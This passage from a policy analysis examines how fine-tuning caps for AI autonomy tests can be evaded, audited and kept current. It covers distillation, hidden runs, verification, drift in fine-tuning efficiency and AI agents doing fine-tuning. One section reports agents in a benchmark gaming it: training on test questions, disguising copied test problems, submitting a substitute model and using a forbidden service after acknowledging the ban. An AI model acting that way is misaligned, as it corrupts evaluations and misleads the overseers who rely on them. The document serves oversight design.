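Adding agent records to earlier training should backfire if the test is competent, because the records would make the model's autonomy easier to elicit, and even a small fine-tuning budget would probably show it. This mainly helps a developer that also tests badly, or one that trains the model to just below the threshold and finishes after the test. Fine-tuning every model on the same data, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose, would help with the first problem. For the second, the regulator could count any training on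 agent records as fine-tuning, whenever it took place. But somebody would then have to decide which of 10 trillion tokens are agent records, and the developer would have to reveal a data mixture that it probably regards as a trade secret.

#### Learning from a stronger model

Knowledge distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked tasks for the example model. Training the student on these tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1% of its original compute. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10²² FLOP, which brings the total to about 0.43%. The run would therefore stay well below a 1% cap even if the rule counted the teacher's compute.

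Imitating a stronger model is a more serious loophole than splitting runs because it can add ability, as Yue and colleagues concluded. Wang and Heckel found that their method of preparing models removed most of the gap between original models and versions fine-tuned for mathematics, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage.

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning as ways around laws with compute thresholds. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of a tenfold saving covers all three techniques.

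The tenfold saving is a rough average of very different cases. One distilled version of the language model BERT was 7.5 times smaller than the original, and another was only 40% smaller. In one comparison, distilled models needed 60% less compute (2.5 times less) than ordinary ones for the same performance, while another project reported 50 times less. Kickstarted agents matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when it was to surpass it. Some of these figures measure size and others measure compute or training steps, so the tenfold figure is better used as a warning that savings can be large than as a number to calculate with.

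If a regulator lowered the cap tenfold for reused models, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for compute thresholds, the cap would fall from 1% to 0.1%, or 10 billion tokens for the example model. The run above would still fit if only its training counted toward the cap. More than 400 repetitions of the s1 training would also fit.

Their other remedy carries over better. They would apply the rules to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's compute. An autonomy rule could likewise require a new test whenever a developer fine-tunes on any amount of an autonomous model's output, which avoids converting the teacher's compute into an equivalent amount of fine-tuning. However, the regulator has to know about the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could train an "incognito" teacher and never release it, so the rule would have to cover internal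 models too. It would also need an exception for text by capable models that is already on the web, or nearly every model would need a new test.

A developer might also add new weights to an existing model and train only those. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion and say it saves 20–76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. If a rule defined fine-tuning only as changing a model's existing weights, the cap would not cover this training. Counting the training of any added weights would fix this, but the cap would then also cover ordinary adapters.

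#### Leaving out failed runs, data and attempts

A developer could make 20 fine-tuning runs, each using 0.2% of the original compute, keep the best one and report 0.2%, although the runs used 4% in total. Whether the other 19 should count depends on the purpose of the cap. The final model learns hardly anything from them, since choosing one run out of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits. But a cap meant to represent an attacker's budget should include them, because an outsider without the developer's experience might have to run a similar search.

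Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. If the example model makes a million attempts of 100,000 tokens and the developer trains on the best tenth, the training takes 0.1% of the original compute. Generating all the attempts takes another 0.33%. Under the European Commission's guidelines for counting the training compute of models that may pose systemic risk, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on 10 counts the compute for all 100. But the guidelines don't require it to count the compute for generating publicly accessible data or for failed experiments in generating data. A developer could therefore avoid counting the compute for its agent records by publishing them before training on them.

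A developer can bypass a compute limit by using training data that takes a lot of human work to make. A thousand day-long records of experts at work might cost $1 million to make, but if each is 10,000 tokens, training the example model on them takes one millionth of its original training compute.

The remedy for hidden runs is to require developers to disclose every run and its score, and preferably to register each run before it starts. This also prevents a developer that wants a low score from submitting only its worst run. However, the records would be long, and anyone who obtained them could learn which training methods work.

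### Seven principles for counting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for laws that use development cost or compute to decide which models to cover. The rules were not written for autonomy tests, but limits on fine-tuning have most of the same gaps.

| Principle | Gap it would help close | What remains open for a fine-tuning cap |
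|---|---|---|
| Count all cost and compute that went into the final system | Uncounted teachers, data generation and discarded runs | A fuller count of the original training also enlarges a percentage cap |
| Exempt free, open resources, except perhaps the developer's own recent ones | Publishing data or a half-finished model to remove it from the count | Somebody else's strong open model can still be a free teacher |
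| Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society | None; it avoids discouraging safety work | Developers may describe agent training as a safety test |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Claims that a figure is unknowable | Developers can choose favourable assumptions |
| Require itemised reports | Split or unexplained runs | A regulator has to find the runs a report omits |
| Set separate limits on cost and compute | Expensive human data and cheap machine-written data | Neither limit measures how much the data teaches |
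| Update the rules regularly | New techniques that the old definitions miss | Developers can use a new technique until the next update |

Counting everything addresses the "distillation loophole". Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose often-quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of R1, one of its teachers. The omission may have been small here, since R1's reported GPU time would add only about $300,000. Leaving out an expensive teacher trained from scratch would understate the budget by much more.

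Policymakers haven't settled whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving it out, and cite a June 2025 draft from the European Commission as support for including it. But under the final version, published that July, developers need not count it. Counting it in full would also be awkward for a fine-tuning cap. If the teacher used ten times as much compute as the student, training the student on a single example from the teacher would count as 1,000% of the student's original compute.

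Casper and colleagues sensibly suggest that regulators might still count open resources, which are otherwise exempt, if the developer itself released them within, for example, six months before development began. A developer then couldn't exempt its own agent records by publishing them the day before it uses them. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't divide a run between them. Developers could still avoid the limit through an informal arrangement, or by releasing resources seven months before development began.

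Their exemption for risk reduction is the hardest to apply here. It covers testing for national security risks, but only if the testing doesn't also make the model more capable. Fine-tuning before an autonomy test, however, is meant to make a copy of the model perform better. A developer would have to justify the exemption in an itemised report, and an auditor would have to judge whether a run was a test or the start of a product.

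Overestimating training compute would also loosen the limit, though this matters little compared with the other gaps. The European Commission accepts training compute estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported amount. An overestimate at the edge of that margin would raise the example model's figure from 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 8.6 × 10²⁴, and a 1% cap from 100 billion tokens to 143 billion.

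### Checking what developers declare

All these remedies depend on finding out what a developer did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends making developers calculate their compute both from the size of the model and its data and from the chips they used. Suppose a developer declares that it fine-tuned the example model on 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If its records show 1,000 chips running for ten hours, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and working at 40% of capacity, the hardware figure is 1.44 × 10²² FLOP. The developer would have to explain the difference, which might come from discarded attempts or an undeclared run.

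Two figures can agree even if both are false, so Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. However, an honest improvement in training would raise the same suspicion. UL2R, the extra training for PaLM that took little compute, might have done so. Cloud records would be stronger evidence, but providers may refuse to reveal what their customers do, and Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand the records.

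Outside estimates are a poor substitute for such records. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% for the share of R1's compute budget spent on post-training, but the share is about 5% by DeepSeek's own numbers. An error of that size, roughly fourfold, could hide a 4% run under a 1% cap.

Erben and colleagues also warn that any definition of training compute gives developers a reason to look for designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. They recommend counting all compute that directly changes a deployed model's weights unless a rule specifically excludes it. If a fine-tuning cap used that default, the developer would have to show that a run was harmless. The default still wouldn't cover human-written data or the training of a teacher model, so a regulator would also need the cost limit and the rule on teachers.

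## Keeping a limit current as fine-tuning improves

A cap on fine-tuning goes out of date even if every tester follows it. Researchers keep finding better data and training methods, so the same amount of compute changes a model more each year. A cap that now prevents testers from teaching a model may not do so in two years.

### How fast a fixed share drifts

Suppose fine-tuning becomes g times as efficient each year, so that a tester needs only 1/g of the compute for the same result. After t years, a share s of training compute has the effect that a share of

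s × gᵗ

has today. To keep the effect constant, the regulator has to cut the share to s/gᵗ. If g is 3, a 1% share buys after two years what 9% buys now, and the share with the effect of today's 1% is about 0.11%. For the example model with 100 billion parameters, that would cut the allowance from 100 billion tokens to about 11 billion.

Nobody seems to have measured g for fine-tuning alone. Most published estimates concern pretraining. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses benchmark scores, finds higher but broadly consistent rates. Those scores come from finished models, so part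 of the difference may reflect better fine-tuning.

Small training runs may have improved much more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain from 2012 to 2023 using small experiments and published results, while the earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain. The paper attributes most of the gap to the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. Fine-tuning runs are small, but they start from large pretrained models, so it isn't clear which rate applies to them.

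The nearest figure for progress in fine-tuning is the informal estimate in Anthropic's 2025 policy of a threefold improvement a year, which also includes tools and prompts. Anthropic tracked this progress by calendar time because it had no more precise measure.

| Assumed yearly gain | Basis | What a 1% share buys after two years | Share with the effect of 1% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2.3% | 0.44% |
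| 1.8 times | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 3.3% | 0.30% |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8% | 0.13% |
| 3 times | Anthropic, post-training enhancements | 9% | 0.11% |
| 5.3 times | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 28% | 0.036% |

The shares in the last column differ by a factor of twelve after only two years, so a regulator that cut its cap by a formula could set it far too high or far too low.

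Training runs are also growing, which raises the allowance under any percentage cap and adds to this drift. If they grow 4.2-fold a year, the rate in Anthropic's 2025 policy, and the growth is split equally between parameters and data, a 1% cap would let a tester fine-tune the example model's successor on 420 billion tokens after two years, instead of 100 billion. If efficiency also tripled each year, those tokens would be equivalent to about 3.8 trillion today. To keep the allowance worth 100 billion of today's tokens, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 0.026%.

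Caps on examples don't grow with the training run, but better data weakens them, as the s1 team found when it replaced its solutions.

### Why one number can't serve both aims for long

A cap on fine-tuning should fall as methods improve if it is meant to keep testers from teaching the model, but not if it is meant to reflect what attackers can do, because attackers benefit from the better methods too.

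At the price used earlier, 1% of the example model's training compute costs $60,000. After two years of threefold annual gains, a cap that still prevented the same amount of teaching would allow about $6,700 of compute. An attacker with $60,000 could then do what costs $540,000 today. After four years, the attacker's $60,000 would be 81 times the cap. Cheaper chips would widen the gap, since the attacker could buy more FLOP for the same money.

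An outdated cap also causes different errors depending on its purpose. If the regulator set it to prevent teaching, testers will increasingly report abilities that they taught the model. This hurts developers, who will ask for a lower cap. If the regulator set it in FLOP to match an attacker's budget, cheaper chips make it too low, and testers miss some of what attackers could do. Developers benefit from that error, so they have little reason to report it. A regulator that waits for complaints would therefore mostly hear arguments for lowering the cap.

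Cutting the cap at a steady rate keeps elicitation separate from teaching only if the compute needed for each falls at about that rate. Suppose that eliciting an ability takes 0.01% of training compute and teaching it takes 3%, so a 1% cap separates them. If the compute needed for teaching falls by a factor of three each year, teaching takes 0.33% after two years, and the 1% cap no longer prevents it. Now suppose the regulator also divides the cap by three each year, but elicitation still takes 0.01%. After five years, the cap is below 0.01%, so testers miss the ability. Teaching then takes only about 0.012%, which leaves almost no room for any cap between the two.

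### Re-testing, amendment, recalibration and expiry

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test a model after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques, so a better technique counts as extra compute. Anthropic estimated it from measures such as the model's loss on test text. The company also aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

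The three-month check matters because better fine-tuning for a narrow skill may barely change the loss on general text. Suppose such gains do not affect the loss at all and amount to a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months. Combined with a nearly fourfold increase from larger training runs, the total increase between tests would be about 5.3-fold, which is within the sixfold buffer. With six months between tests, it would be about 6.9-fold, which exceeds the buffer.

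Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months in October 2024. According to its record of changes, its latest tests had finished three days late, and the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Frequent re-testing lets testers adopt new methods sooner but gives them less time to use those methods well. Anthropic also acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence.

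The current version relies more on the calendar. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The rules on timing no longer mention effective compute. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat old tests with new fine-tuning methods, so a new report could include an out-of-date score for an older model.

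Legislators can also let an agency change the number. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. These thresholds help determine which models the Act treats as posing systemic risk, but they don't limit fine-tuning before a test. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission can revise its one-third threshold for modifiers more easily because that figure is in its guidelines, not the Act.

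California's SB 1047 would have had a state body, the Government Operations Agency, set the bill's compute thresholds from 2027, including the one for fine-tuning. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so this approach was never tried.

Lowering the threshold in the AI Act brings more models under the stricter rules, but lowering a fine-tuning cap would have the opposite effect, because more models would pass as tools. An agency that copied these powers for a fine-tuning cap should therefore have to show that any lower cap still allows fine-tuning to elicit abilities known to be present.

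Recalibration could supply that evidence. A regulator that set its cap by testing models with known abilities could repeat the tests each year on the same models with the newest fine-tuning methods. Because the models haven't changed, any change in the results must come from the fine-tuning or from chance. Suppose that in the first year, fine-tuning at the cap teaches the ability to one of ten models that lack it, and two years later it teaches six of the ten. Without estimating g, the regulator could lower the cap until the number falls back to one, then check whether fine-tuning still elicits the ability from models that have it.

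With only ten models of each kind, this would detect only large changes, since a rise from one to three could easily be chance. As the reference models age, fine-tuning methods designed for newer models might also do little for them, so the regulator would underestimate the drift unless it kept adding new models whose abilities it could establish some other way.

An expiry date pushes the regulator to decide on a new cap, but the rule has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the date. If testing continues without a cap, most capable models will probably end up in the autonomous tier, whereas none will if testing stops. Keeping the old cap until a new one is ready avoids both outcomes but removes most of the pressure to act. The period before expiry also has to be short, because if fine-tuning improves threefold each year, the effect of a fixed cap grows by a factor of 1.7 in six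 months, 3 in a year and 5.2 in eighteen months.

Test results could also expire. A model that passed as a tool might keep that status for a year and then need a new test with current methods. Retesting would be expensive for developers with many old models on sale, though they could withdraw the ones few customers use.

### Weights that are already public

If a re-test shows that an older model is autonomous, a developer that kept the weights private can still respond. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do if it found that it had under-elicited a deployed model. It would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, add safeguards. The company expected that the safety buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

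None of this changes copies of published weights. A re-test or recalibration can give hosting companies and likely targets a useful but limited warning. An amended threshold can put new duties on the developer or on websites that distribute the model, although Article 51(3) doesn't specify how a changed threshold applies to models already on the market. When a tool classification expires, companies may have to stop selling products built on the model, but people who downloaded the weights can keep using them.

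Stolen weights raise the same problem. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic saw a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread on its own after later improvements in post-training, because the size of such improvements is hard to predict.

A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to allow for future methods in the first test. If people will use the model for three years and fine-tuning becomes three times as efficient each year, an attacker with $1 million at the end of the third year can do what would cost $27 million today. Few developers could afford to test at that level, and none can test methods that haven't been invented yet, so part of the allowance would have to be a safety margin added to the score. The same model could then reasonably pass if its developer hosts it and fail if the developer wants to release the weights.

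### When AI agents do the fine-tuning

The result of a fixed fine-tuning budget also depends on the skill of whoever does the fine-tuning, which may now be an AI agent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such agents can fine-tune other models. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. It received no training data or starter code, so it had to find data and write the training program itself, then submit a fine-tuned model. The study used four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, coding, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice.

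This is a very small budget as a share of pretraining compute. If the processor can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and works at 40% of capacity, ten hours come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba pretrained one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the agent's budget was less than 0.002% of pretraining compute. A cap of 1% would permit about 600 such runs. Renting the processor for ten hours costs up to about $30.

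The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. In some narrow cases, agents did better than the developers. One using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. However, Google had trained its version for general use, while the agent was working on only one benchmark.

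Most of the gain looks like elicitation. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the original models' prompts, without fine-tuning, the average rose to 18.1%. On six of the seven benchmarks, the best agent's score was between 7 points below and 3 points above that of the prompted models. Its lead came from function calling, a test of exact syntax, where it scored 75.9% and the prompted models scored 1.7%.

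Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% mainly by getting models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting close to 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new methods. So a better agent might move from eliciting to teaching without using more compute.

The agents improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% roughly six months later. The gain over the original models' 7.5% grew from 2.4 points to 15.7 on the same hardware allowance. Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped after two or three of its ten hours, so the larger gain doesn't mean that fine-tuning became six times as efficient. Developers have since released stronger agents, so 23.2% probably understates what an agent can now achieve in ten hours.

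#### Rule-breaking by the agents

Rank and colleagues prohibited agents from training on test questions or submitting a different model. They used another AI model to check each run, and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the original model's score. In the last group of agents they evaluated, the checker flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

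Some violations were blatant. An agent using MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of the science test, repeated ten times. Another, using Kimi K2.5, abandoned fine-tuning and submitted a ready-made instruction-tuned model. Other violations were harder to spot. In one run, Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and changed only the function names. In another, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's service, then did so several hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in its context.

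In an autonomy test, such behaviour could produce a false alarm. Separating practice tasks from test tasks, as METR does, would prevent the worst cases. It would also stop a subtler practice, in which Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures. But an agent could still mislead the tester by secretly substituting a different model, so somebody has to check the submitted weights and training logs.

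#### A cap that no longer fixes the difficulty of the test

The agents' average scores ranged from 7.2%, slightly worse than no fine-tuning, to 23.2%, though all had the same ten hours on the same processor. If a regulator had specified only the compute, the result would have depended largely on which agent was used. The software around the agent also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative.

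The agent's reasoning uses compute that a cap on fine-tuning wouldn't count. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 17.8% at its high setting, which used 2.8 times as many tokens. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max did slightly worse at the high setting than at medium. Still, a tester who wanted a different result could change this setting without using more of the fine-tuning allowance.

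A rule could name one agent and its settings along with the compute limit. This would make tests comparable across models, but outsiders would soon have a better agent than the official one. If the rule instead required the best available agent, testers would have an agent as good as the ones outsiders use, but the same compute limit would allow more teaching after each new release.

A new agent can also arrive faster than a regulator can respond. Under the AI Act, the period for objections alone lasts three to six months, and the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took about six months. It would make more sense to recalibrate when agents change than on a set date. The regulator could run each new agent on a fixed set of models, as Rank and colleagues did, and recheck the cap whenever scores rose by more than an agreed amount.

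Better agents also change which attackers the regulator has to consider. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's score from zero on a first check of 20 coding problems to 37.3% on 150. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $4.62 in fees, plus processor rental. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, but someone without that expertise could now pay for a run like this one.
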